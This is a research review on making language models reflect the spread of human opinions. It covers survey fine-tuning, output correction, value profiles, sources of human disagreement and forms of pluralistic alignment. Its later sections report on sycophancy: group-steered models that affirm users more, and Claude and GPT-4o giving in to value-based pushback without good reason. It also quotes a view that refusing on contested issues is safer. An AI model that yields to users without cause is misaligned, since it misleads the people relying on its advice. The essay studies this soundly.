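More than half of this gain comes from making the answers less extreme. When Jo applied a single temperature to all of the original model's probabilities, which adds no knowledge about any question, the distance fell from 0.22 to 0.17.

Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others, including religion, politics and the environment. The distance fell for every pair of topics but one. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions. Flatter answers would reduce the distance on any topic, so the differences between pairs are better evidence of real transfer than the improvement in nearly all pairs.

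The training also had side effects. The model trained on polls became less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports. Jo suggests that learning to spread probability over lettered options led the model to do the same when only one was right. In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on answers from *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people questions such as what people read besides books. The distance between the model's answers and people's answers to new questions fell by 0.07, to 0.67, but the model now usually stopped before the punchline when asked for a joke.

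These results come from one small model, and larger models may keep their other abilities better. A developer could also avoid the problem by using the trained model only for forecasts and leaving the chatbot unchanged.

### Correcting the output afterwards

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and correct its predictions, as Kambhatla and colleagues did with regression. For example, a model might predict shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 for a question's four options when the real shares are 0.25, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.15. Each option gives a pair of predicted and real shares, such as 0.6 and 0.25. The regression uses many such pairs to estimate the real share from the predicted one. The researchers then apply it to new questions and rescale the corrected shares to add up to 1.

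The correction improved the alignment score in 94.8 percent of the combinations of model, survey and method, and by an average of 16.3 percent over all combinations. However, some groups' scores got worse. Between one and ten known distributions could be enough to learn the correction.

The correction uses only the size of each predicted share. In the example, it adjusts the second and third options identically because the model gave both 0.2, although people chose one five times as often as the other. It can therefore make a model's predictions less extreme, but it can't add knowledge the model lacks about a question or a group.

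In some cases the regression may have done little more than flatten the answers. On the World Values Survey, without group labels, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method had the same corrected score, 80.3. The most likely explanation is that the regression had learned to give every option about the same share, whatever the model had predicted. The test was also small, because the researchers held out only a tenth of the questions, which is about four from this survey and one or two from the smallest of the three.

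Group labels still added little once the predictions had been corrected. With written percentages, the average score was 85.1 without a label and 86.2 with one.

### Sampling value profiles

Dynamic Moral Profiling, the method that Russo and colleagues developed for their forum dilemmas, describes people by the values they appeal to instead of by demographic traits. It uses the 60 values they had found in the explanations and has four steps:

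1. Count how often people mention each value across all the dilemmas.
2. Adjust these frequencies for each topic, since people don't cite the same values in disputes about money and disputes about weddings.
3. For each verdict needed, draw a small set of values at random from the topic's frequencies and give each a weight.
4. Ask the model to judge the dilemma in the light of those values.

Each run gets a different profile, so the verdicts can vary for the same kind of reason that people's verdicts do. The profile doesn't contain a verdict, and the model could still reach its usual verdict and justify it with different values.

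Russo and colleagues report that the method improved alignment by 64.3 percent, measured by the gap between the share of people and the share of model runs that found the behaviour acceptable. The average gap was 8 percentage points, down from 22 for the best alternative, a panel of ten models. The 64.3 percent figure doesn't measure how many verdicts were right or how closely the model's reasons resembled people's. The model's reasons also became more varied, with the ten most common values falling from 81.6 to 51.3 percent of all mentions.

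The team drew the profiles partly from explanations of the same dilemmas it used for testing, which could have inflated the result. On 300 other dilemmas, the gap still fell from 24 points to 11, so most of the benefit remained. Random variation alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement either, because the gap didn't shrink when the team drew profiles from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, such as care and fairness.

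The reported gap of 5 points on the most contested dilemmas, down from 31, looks too small. With about 32 independent runs per dilemma, even a model whose probabilities exactly matched the human vote would miss a near-even split by about seven points on average through chance alone. The overall gap of 8 points doesn't have this problem.

The method steers a model toward the answers of one online community and needs that community's written explanations to do so. It could in principle use a narrower group's explanations, but most surveys record only which option people chose.

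### Differences within a group disappear

A persona prompt can make a model answer like one typical member of a group, losing the variety within the group. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of steering Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, toward ten groups in the World Values Survey. One was a persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, an existing set of versions of Phi-3, each trained on Reddit posts by members of one group. Each version answered 193 questions 500 times.

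Without steering, the model's answers varied less than people's. Persona prompts reduced the variation further and often produced the same answer in every run. For many groups, OpinionGPT's answers varied more than those of the real group. OpinionGPT was still closer to people's answers than persona prompting for eight of the ten groups.

Stereotyping is easier to see when models write freely. Lutz and colleagues also had their models describe themselves as members of 15 groups. Descriptions of Black personas often contained words such as "resilience" and "strength", and those of Middle Eastern personas often mentioned faith. Descriptions of nonbinary personas were among the most similar to one another. When an English prompt asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8 percent of its self-descriptions were not in English, compared with none when the prompt used an interview format.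 Signalling the group through a surname also reduced stereotyping, although the models sometimes treated a person with a surname common among Black Americans as living in France.

### Links between a person's answers are lost

A model can match a group's distribution of answers on every question and still combine those answers in ways that nobody in the group does. Suppose half of a group would report both the friend in the expenses case and a colleague who steals office supplies, while the other half would report neither. A model that draws the two answers independently, with a 0.5 probability of reporting in each case, matches the group on both questions. But half of its simulated people would report one offence and not the other, which nobody in the group would do.

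Williams and colleagues tested a related property. They calculated each group's average answer to each question, leaving out 18 questions whose options had no order. For every pair of questions, they then calculated the correlation across the ten groups. If groups that care more about religion also show more respect for authority, for example, that pair has a positive correlation. They did the same with the models' answers, and finally measured how well the models' correlations matched the human ones:

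| | Match with the human correlations |
|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 |
| Human answers shuffled between groups | −0.004 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | 0.999 |

Both methods did only slightly better than shuffled answers. OpinionGPT did better than persona prompts on single questions but worse on the links between them. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the match rose to 0.240 for persona prompts and fell to −0.018 for OpinionGPT.

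This shows that the models didn't reproduce how the ten groups differ across questions. It doesn't directly test whether one person's answers fit together, because the correlations use group averages and the models answered each question separately. To test that, a model would have to answer the whole questionnaire as one person, with its earlier answers in view. Phi-3 is also far weaker than current models. But the human halves agree so closely that sampling error can't explain the result.

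The lost links matter most to researchers who want to replace a survey with simulated people. Someone who only needs the percentages for one question can ignore them.

### Steering can change how a model treats its user

Training a model on a group's opinions may also affect its sycophancy. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used three methods to steer four open models toward each of 13 American groups, such as Democrats, women and people with low incomes. This produced 156 steered models.

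One method was a persona prompt. The other two used pairs of replies to a question based on a poll. In each pair, one reply argued for the group's most common answer and the other for a different answer. *Supervised fine-tuning* trained the model to copy the first reply, while *direct preference optimisation* trained it to make the first reply more likely relative to the second.

The training steered the models toward the target group's answers. On new questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the original models chose the target group's answer 29.1 percent of the time. This rose to 30.2 percent with a persona prompt, 37.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 40.6 percent after preference optimisation.

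To measure sycophancy, Zhao and colleagues used 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had blamed the poster. Another model rated how strongly each reply affirmed the poster and how far it accepted the poster's account. They also used factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer or challenged a correct one by asking "Are you sure?" Neither the posts nor the questions clearly indicated the user's group, and the trained models had no persona in their prompts, so their changes must have come from the training.

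Preference optimisation raised some measures of sycophancy and lowered others. On average, models trained toward Democrats affirmed the author more, with increases in three of the four models, while those trained toward Republicans affirmed the author less, with decreases in all four. However, the Democrat-trained models accepted less of the author's framing, and all four abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged. Because changes in opposite directions partly cancel, a single average over the seven measures would hide about half of the change.

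Affirming the author more is not necessarily sycophancy. As Zhao and colleagues note, a model that has learned a group's views on family duty may judge a family dispute differently because of those views, whoever is asking. The factual questions are clearer evidence because they have right answers. The study steered models only toward each group's most common answer, so it can't show whether training on each group's full distribution of answers, as with SubPOP, would have the same side effects.

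### When is a group label worth using?

The best argument for steering by group is that it makes a minority's answers visible. If a group is 5 percent of the population, a model can be completely wrong about it and still be only 0.05 away from the population's overall shares. A separate prediction for the group can be compared with the group's real answers, although a small group needs extra respondents for the comparison to be reliable. Suh and colleagues suggest using such predictions to test a survey in advance and to decide which groups need more respondents, but they don't propose replacing the respondents.

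Critics object that a group label explains little about any one person. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of an equally large group would report the friend. Knowing someone's group raises the chance of guessing their answer correctly from 50 to 60 percent, but group membership explains only 4 percent of the variance in answers. Kambhatla and colleagues also warn that evaluating models by demographic group risks treating a shared trait as if it determined what people believe.

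Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses. A forecast that 60 percent of a group would choose "report" can be accurate, but a chatbot that advised every member to report would contradict the views of the other 40 percent.

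## When is human disagreement information and when is it error?

A model that matches people's answers exactly also matches their mistakes. If 45 percent of respondents choose "keep quiet" in the expenses case, some may have thought hard about loyalty, while others may have clicked without reading. Researchers need to know why respondents disagreed before they use the distribution of answers as a target.

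### Five reasons for a split vote

| Source of the split | Example in the expenses case | What to do when scoring a model |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | Someone clicks the first option to finish sooner | Remove these answers or correct the shares |
| Misread or confusing text | Someone thinks the friend took the trips but lost the receipts | Rewrite the scenario and ask again |
| Missing facts | One person pictures a $40 train fare, another pictures years of fraud | Keep the split for forecasts, but state the amount before comparing values |
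| Different factual beliefs | One person expects the friend to repay the money, another doesn't | Keep the split for forecasts, and ask about the belief separately |
| Different values | Two people agree on every fact, but one puts loyalty first and the other honesty | Keep the split, and don't count either answer as a mistake |

What counts as an error also depends on what the researcher wants to predict. A researcher forecasting the raw survey result should include careless clicks and misreadings, because the result will contain them. A researcher who wants to know what people think about reporting friends should try to remove both.

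People may sincerely give different answers to a moral question because it omits facts or because their factual beliefs differ, even if they agree about morality. Suppose some people picture a $40 fare and others picture a $10,000 fraud. If everyone who pictured the fare would report a $10,000 fraud, stating the amount would end the dispute. Asking how much money was involved may be a model's best reply, but a test with two fixed options gives no credit for it.

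### Correcting for random clicks

Suppose a fraction r of respondents click at random between two options. Half of them land on each option, so

observed share = (1 − r) × true share + r/2

and therefore

true share = (observed share − r/2) / (1 − r)

If 10 percent of people click at random between two options, about 5 percent of all answers will be random clicks on "keep quiet". If 5 percent of people choose "keep quiet" in total, its true share among those who didn't click at random is (0.05 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0. Random clicks could then account for the whole minority, and a model that gives "keep quiet" no probability may be exactly right. If 23 percent choose it, the true share is (0.23 − 0.05)/0.9, or 20 percent. With more than two options, the amount to subtract is the share of people who click at random divided by the number of options.

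Researchers can estimate r, the share of people who click at random, by adding a check question with an obvious answer. A random clicker passes a two-option check half the time, so if 5 percent of people fail, about 10 percent are probably clicking at random. Removing only those who fail leaves about half of the random clickers in the sample.

The corrected size of a large minority doesn't depend much on the estimate of r, the share of people who click at random. If the observed minority is 23 percent, the true share is about 22 percent when r is 5 percent and 16 percent when r is 20 percent. Random clicks could explain the whole minority only if r were 46 percent. The correction assumes that careless people choose both options equally often. Some always click the first one, so researchers should shuffle the order of the options.

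### Asking the same people again

People who click at random will often change their answers if they see the same scenario again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, checked for such changes in choices about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 scenarios, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their details to make the repeats harder to notice.

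The team calculated how often each person chose their own more frequent answer to each repeated scenario. The average was 99.0 to 99.6 percent on three scenarios where nearly everyone agreed, and 85.8 to 87.9 percent on three controversial ones. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59 percent.

Choices split 53–47 in the most evenly divided scenario, which involved two patients waiting for a kidney. One would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years, while the other would gain 20 years and had waited three. They also differed in weight, working hours and elderly dependents. The reported average and spread of people's consistency imply that two answers from the same person would differ about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for answers from two different people. Most of the split therefore came from lasting differences between people,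 but a substantial part came from individuals changing their answers.

Those changes were not necessarily careless. The researchers discarded sessions in which people failed an attention check. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2 percent of trials, so accidental clicks explain little of the inconsistency. People changed their answers more on scenarios they found difficult. Someone who is torn between two patients may choose differently on different days, and a survey of opinion should record that indecision too.

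Retesting also shows how much careful people still disagree. Bazaid and Zubiaga had three native speakers label Arabic comments for sexism. The annotators got 95 to 100 percent of the hidden check items right, and when they relabeled 96 comments, they repeated their earlier label 93.4 percent of the time on average. If any two annotators had disagreed only as often as one annotator changed a label, the three would have split on about 10 percent of comments, but they split on 34.1 percent.

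The three Moroccan annotators probably disagreed partly because they drew the line in different places. The share of comments they labelled sexist ranged from 33 to 55 percent. But a stable answer can still be a mistake, since someone may misunderstand a scenario the same way every time.

### Adding raters

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement among many respondents is only noise around one true answer. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 online workers per pair to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first, on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

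If everyone is estimating the same true value, the ratings should form a single bell curve, but if people fall into two camps, there should be two peaks. For each pair of sentences, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single curve and one that could use several. They then compared how well the models predicted those ten ratings.

The ratings for most pairs had one peak. But for 20 percent of pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally helped predict the ratings of people whose answers had not been used to fit the models. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. The researchers had removed 14 workers whose ratings agreed unusually poorly with other people's, which could have hidden some real disagreement.

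This test needs a rating scale, because careless answers also persist in a two-option vote. If 10 percent of people click at random, they will add about 5 percent of the vote to each option, however many people respond. More raters reduce sampling error, but the researcher still has to correct for random clicks.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also checked whether people disagreed because they lacked context. Workers judged single words, full sentences, or a sentence that followed a paragraph. The variance of their ratings rose with the amount of text, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort, which could make answers noisier. But random noise wouldn't explain why the evidence that workers split into groups with different views was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

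Adding general background to the expenses case could likewise give people more to disagree about. It seems better to add only the fact that people are making different assumptions about, such as the amount of money.

### Collecting reasons and checking them

The reason a person gives often shows where their answer came from. In the expenses case, "the friend did travel" is a misreading, "it was probably only a train fare" fills in a missing fact, "the friend will pay it back" is a factual belief, and "you don't turn in a friend" is a value.

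*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure for separating errors from real differences of interpretation. It used 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 votes per item. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, 1,933 in total.

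At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. The team counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

One text said that the price of newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the statement to judge was that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither", because the text doesn't give a maximum. A third answered "contradiction" and later rejected their own explanation, though two colleagues accepted it. The fourth answered "follows", but all four annotators rejected their explanation. Under the team's rule, both "contradiction" and "follows" were errors.

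Annotators stood by 88.6 percent of their explanations. When each label was counted once per item, 129 of the 878 labels were errors under the team's rule. Removing them reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so errors explained some, but far from all, of the disagreement.

A stricter rule, which required at least two of the other three annotators to accept an explanation, reduced the average to 1.28. But that rule can also remove a sincere minority reading just because it is unpopular, so the annotators' judgments of their own work are the fairer test.

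The study also shows that an answer's rarity is weak evidence of error. Of the 100 labels with the fewest votes from the original crowd of 100 people, only 35 were errors by the team's rule, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Approval from the other annotators was a better guide, as 47 of the 100 labels with the least approval were errors. A researcher who discards every answer below some share of the vote will therefore lose many answers that people can defend.

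Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose items from a dataset already known for disagreement, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary scenarios. The procedure could still work for moral questions if respondents explain their choices and review them a few weeks later.

### Predicting answers from beliefs and values

Random clicks shouldn't depend on what people care about, so if most people who rank loyalty above honesty choose "keep quiet" and most of the others choose "report", carelessness can't explain the pattern. But the lack of such a pattern doesn't show that people were careless, because group labels such as age and gender are crude and can fail to predict sincere answers.

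The same approach can separate factual beliefs from values. Suppose the researcher also asks whether the friend would repay the money, and the 100 respondents answer as follows:

| | Report | Keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Expect repayment | 10 | 40 |
| Don't expect repayment | 45 | 5 |

The overall vote is still 55–45, but most of the split follows whether people believe the friend will repay. People may also adjust their beliefs to justify a choice they have already made. A stronger test is to give a random half of respondents a version in which the friend certainly repays, and the other half a version in which the friend doesn't. Any split within either version can't come from that belief, unless people ignore what the scenario tells them.

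Bazaid and Zubiaga describe an earlier Arabic dataset, ArMIS, in which three annotators of different gender and religiosity differed systematically in what they judged to be misogynistic. With so few annotators, nobody can tell whether gender, religiosity or personal habit caused the differences.

### Rating clarity

Researchers can't easily spot divisive items from their sentence structure. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) examined 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI for words such as "not", "most" and "only", which change what follows from a sentence. These features explained only a few percent of the differences in entropy between items. Asking respondents whether a scenario is confusing is more direct.

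Dillion and colleagues did so to re-examine a criticism of their earlier work. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* had changed the meaning of 30 of their moral scenarios by altering a few words in each. Models matched people's ratings much less well on the new versions, but some of these were strange, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten."

People found the changed scenarios more confusing than the originals, with average confusion ratings of 2.70 and 1.45. Their moral judgments also varied more, with an average standard deviation of 1.66 against 1.30. Dillion and colleagues then estimated how much worse the models did on the changed scenarios:

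| | Extra model error on changed scenarios |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.08 |
| Adjusted for confusion | 0.63 |
| Adjusted for confusion and variation in people's ratings | 0.44 |

The last figure is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show the extra error disappeared. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes the full original gap. The last adjustment may also remove too much. Ratings vary more when a scenario is confusing, but also when it is clear and people disagree about it, and poor performance on clear scenarios would be a real failure of the model. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge this.

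Their own reworded scenarios, which also changed the moral meaning, are better evidence because people found them nearly as clear as the originals. The models' extra error on these was only 0.08, so poorly written scenarios probably caused a good part of the earlier failure.

Models could help find confusing scenarios before a survey begins. GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5.

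### Separating interpretation from inconsistent reporting

In April 2026, Chew and colleagues combined several of these ideas in one statistical framework. It separates the answer a person believes is right from the answer that person reports. The first part is

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the shared interpretation of item j, and δᵢⱼ is person i's lasting departure from it. The reported answer also depends on the item's difficulty, the person's general habits, and momentary lapses. In the expenses case, always putting loyalty first is a lasting departure, while meaning to choose "report" but clicking the wrong button is a reporting error.

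They applied the framework to the VariErr data and modelled whether each annotator accepted each explanation. The model estimated how much acceptance varied with four things:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| The item | 0.94 |
| The person judging the explanation | 1.16 |
| The person who wrote it | 0.02 |
| The particular pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 |

If the differences are mainly between items, people may be looking for the same answer and finding some items harder than others. Differences mainly between writers and between pairings suggest that people are applying different standards. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual interpretations better than a single shared truth.

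The variances seem more mixed than that. Items account for about four times as much variance as pairings do. Judges account for the most, but some of that may reflect how strict each of the four people was. In a separate analysis, how often annotators rejected their own explanations varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items. This pattern fits the researchers' conclusion, but differences in strictness could also produce it.

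The researchers warn against reading too much into such patterns. Two annotators may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences. Experts and beginners may also form separate camps without both being right.

### The case for the majority

The best argument for discarding the minority's answers is *Condorcet's jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and one of them is correct. An odd number n of people vote independently, and each has a probability p of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

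P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

If people vote independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as more people vote. When each person is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time with three voters, 85 percent with 25, and 98 percent with 101. A 60–40 vote can then identify the correct answer almost perfectly, and the 40 percent are mistaken.

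The theorem needs all three of its assumptions:

- **A correct answer.** "Did the trips take place?" has one, because the scenario states it.
- **Independence.** If 101 people all repeat what one commentator said, their majority is no more reliable than the commentator.
- **Better-than-chance judgment.** If each person is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

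Majority voting works well against careless clicks and individual misreadings. It also works for factual questions on which people have some independent knowledge. It fails when most readers misread the text in the same way.

### The perspectivist reply

*Perspectivism* is the view that datasets should keep people's differing answers instead of reducing them to one label. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made an influential early argument for it in their 2015 article "Truth Is a Lie". According to Bazaid and Zubiaga's summary, Aroyo and Welty held that disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the items rather than from annotators' errors. In 2022, Barbara Plank introduced the term *human label variation* for such differences and argued that they matter for how researchers collect data and train and evaluate models.

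Perspectivists can accept that people make mistakes, but they object to treating every minority answer as a mistake without checking. VariErr, which Plank also co-wrote, found many errors alongside the variation.

The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer which the votes help to reveal, and this assumption fails in a dispute about values. If two people agree on all the facts of the expenses case but rank loyalty and honesty differently, polling more people shows which ranking is more common, not which is right. Some philosophers hold that moral questions have correct answers, but even then the theorem is hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to check that people do better than chance. People who grew up with the same moral teaching also may not judge independently.

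### Sincere answers can still be prejudiced

A split can pass all of these tests and still come from a shared error. If many people wrongly believe that the law requires them to report a colleague's fraud, they will repeat their answer when asked again and stand by their reasons, and more raters from the same population will give that answer too. Asking about the belief would expose the mistake, but a researcher might not think to ask.

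Prejudice is harder to detect because people may not mention or even notice it. Suppose a researcher writes two versions of the expenses case, one giving the friend a name common in an ethnic minority and the other a majority name, and assigns them at random. If 70 percent choose "report" in the first version and 55 percent in the second, the name has changed the answers of at least 15 percent of people, apart from sampling error. Someone who saw only one version could still give a careful, stable answer and a respectable reason, such as honesty at work.

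The majority can be prejudiced too. In this example, "report" is the majority answer in both versions, so a model that always chose it would score perfectly on majority agreement, and that score would not show that the friend's name had affected the vote.

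## Should a model's own answers follow the human distribution?

Suppose the friend in the expenses case has claimed a single false train fare of $40. Of 100 people, 85 would keep quiet and tell the friend to pay it back, and 15 would report the friend. They all read the case carefully and disagree only about whether loyalty or honesty matters more, so the split isn't noise. A forecast of these answers should be 85–15. It is less clear what a model should say when a user in this position asks what to do.

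### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three aims for a model when people's values differ. In the train fare case they lead to quite different behaviour:

- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a stated population does. If 100 users ask about the fare, the model tells about 85 of them to keep quiet and about 15 to report.
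- *Steerable pluralism* means following a stated perspective. If a user says that honesty at work comes first, the model recommends reporting. If the user puts loyalty first, it recommends keeping quiet. The 85–15 vote plays no part.
- *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers. Every user gets both options, with the reasons for each. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.

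Overton pluralism depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if people can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority across different backgrounds agrees with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population agree. They don't say how large an overwhelming majority must be. If 85 percent is enough, "keep quiet" counts as correct and the model can leave out reporting. They also suggest asking people directly which answers are reasonable, which seems a better test because someone who would keep quiet may still think reporting is reasonable.

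Wu and Bodhwani propose two scores for Overton pluralism. *Coverage* is the share of people's supported views that a reply includes, and *validity* is the share of views in the reply that people support. If the supported views are keeping quiet and reporting, a reply that mentions only keeping quiet has a coverage of 0.5 and a validity of 1. A reply that mentions both, plus blackmailing the friend, has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.67.

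Few researchers have tested this aim against human answers. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that tested at least one of the three aims against a stated group of people. They counted 38 combinations of aim and group type in these studies, of which 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and only four Overton.

### The argument for matching

The argument for giving each answer as often as people do has three premises:

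1. Reasonable people disagree about what to do.
2. No answer has a better claim than the others to be the model's answer.
3. One model advises a huge number of users, so if it always gives the majority answer, the minority answer disappears from its advice.

The first premise is true by assumption in the train fare example, and close splits are common elsewhere. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined international survey questions country by country. In 56.8 percent of question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60 percent of the vote. Survey questions tend to cover disputed topics, though, so everyday dilemmas may divide people less often.

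The second premise is the weakest, because it doesn't support an 85–15 split. If neither answer has a better claim, the obvious policy is to give each half the time. An 85–15 split requires the further premise that each *person* should have an equal say in what the model tells users. The model would then, in effect, pick a survey respondent at random and give that person's answer.

Lotteries can be a fair way to allocate something scarce, and *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) defends them for decisions that rely on machine learning. But the entrants in a kidney lottery are patients who need the kidney, whereas survey respondents have no comparable claim to a say in whether a stranger reports a friend.

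It is also unclear which population a model should match, a question Sorensen and colleagues raise about general chatbots such as ChatGPT. If 85 percent of people in one country would keep quiet but only 40 percent in another would, a model that gives both countries equal weight would say "keep quiet" 62.5 percent of the time, which matches neither country.

The third premise is more convincing. Russo and colleagues conclude that models already tend to approximate majority opinion. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine what happens when everyone relies on the same algorithm. They reject the common objection that this shuts more people out of work, because if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants will go without one however many algorithms employers use. But they point out that film awards are different, because every jury can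 choose the same actor. Advice is like the awards, since a model can tell every user to keep quiet.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm may explore too little. In their simulation, people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates, and everyone picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option does badly by chance early on, people abandon it and never find out that it was better. When the researchers divide people into separate groups that don't share their records, this happens less often.

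Similarly, if nobody ever reports a friend over a small fraud, nobody learns how reporting usually turns out. This is a good reason to want some variety in advice, but it doesn't favour a ratio of 85 to 15 over any other. Hedden and Raghavan also note that a little randomness, or users with different preferences, can provide enough exploration.

The three premises therefore support keeping the minority answer available. A model can do that by drawing its answers at random, but also by following each user's values or presenting both options.

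Even researchers who build models to match human disagreement don't recommend drawing every answer at random. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models instead of one, and weights them so that the total weight of the models that score one reply above another matches the share of people who prefer that reply. In the train fare case, models with a total weight of 0.85 would score "keep quiet" higher. The squared error would be 0, compared with 0.0225 (0.15²) for a single reward model that always scores the majority's choice higher. On four real datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single one on this measure.

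A developer can then train one language model on each reward model and pick one at random to answer each request. Halpern and colleagues think this is especially useful for creative work, such as writing stories, where users benefit from variety. They don't want the model to mirror the population on highly contested or sensitive issues, where they say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

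### What random draws do to users

Suppose a share p of people choose the majority answer, and a model draws its answers in the same proportions. The chance that it agrees with a randomly chosen person is

p² + (1 − p)²

The first term is the chance that both choose the majority answer, and the second is the chance that both choose the minority answer. For the train fare this is 0.7225 + 0.0225, or 74.5 percent. A model that always says "keep quiet" agrees with 85 percent of people. Psychologists call the first strategy *probability matching*, and it does worse than always giving the majority answer unless people are evenly split or unanimous:

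| Human split | Always the majority answer | Random draws | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 55% | 50.5% | 4.5 points |
| 75–25 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 85–15 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points |
| 95–5 | 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 points |

Random draws don't help people in the minority much either. Of 100 typical users, 15 would want to report the friend. The model would also recommend reporting about 15 times, but only about two of those recommendations would go to users who want to report. The other 13 or so would go to users who would rather keep quiet.

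A defender of matching can rightly reply that good advice doesn't have to agree with the person who asks for it. Hearing the other side might help someone who was about to keep quiet out of habit. But in that case the model should recommend reporting because there is a good reason to report. If it draws its answers at random, two users with identical problems can get opposite advice purely by chance.

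Critics also object that popularity doesn't make an action right. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model which matches a population will repeat that population's harmful views in proportion to how common they are. But this objection is at least as strong against always giving the majority answer. If 85 percent of people favour something wrong, a model that samples from the human distribution will give that answer 85 percent of the time, while a model that follows the majority will give it every time.

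Sorensen and colleagues suggest removing unreasonable answers before matching the distribution of the rest. This would help, but someone would then have to judge which answers are reasonable instead of relying on the vote.

Snoswell and colleagues raise a further problem, which is that the combined judgments of a group can contradict each other even if every member is consistent. Suppose three people consider the train fare:

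| | Was the false claim deliberate? | Should you report deliberate false claims? | Should you report this one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Although each person's answers are consistent, the majority answers contradict each other. A model that always gave the majority answer would answer that the claim was deliberate, that you should report deliberate claims, and that you shouldn't report this one. A model that drew each answer separately from the human distribution could contradict itself in the same way.

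### A user sees one reply

Even if a model's answers to 100 users perfectly match the human distribution, none of those users may be able to tell, since each sees only one reply. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that pluralism depends on how a model handles disagreement within a conversation. This is separate from whether its replies across all users match the human distribution.

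A sycophantic model can match the human distribution without showing users any view but their own. Suppose the 85 users who prefer to keep quiet and the 15 who prefer to report each tell the model their preference, and it agrees with each of them. Its answers split 85–15, so their total variation distance from the human answers is 0, but no user has heard a different view from the model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues looked for this behaviour in conversations about health, money, work and other subjects. A user made a claim involving values, then pushed back on the model's reply without offering new evidence or arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 percent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4 percent of 100. Annotators judged that Claude had a good reason in only 18.4 percent of the replies in which it changed its position, and GPT-4o in only 11.2 percent.

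These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they were. In a third of the prompts, the user's original claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it could be an improvement. The annotators also had to count unclear cases as giving in to pressure.

The paper's overall score is harder to trust. It multiplies three ratings between 0 and 1, one of which measures whether the model acknowledges the limits of its perspective in its second reply. Claude did so in only 11.6 percent of its second replies, so its average score can't be higher than 0.116, but the paper reports 0.21.

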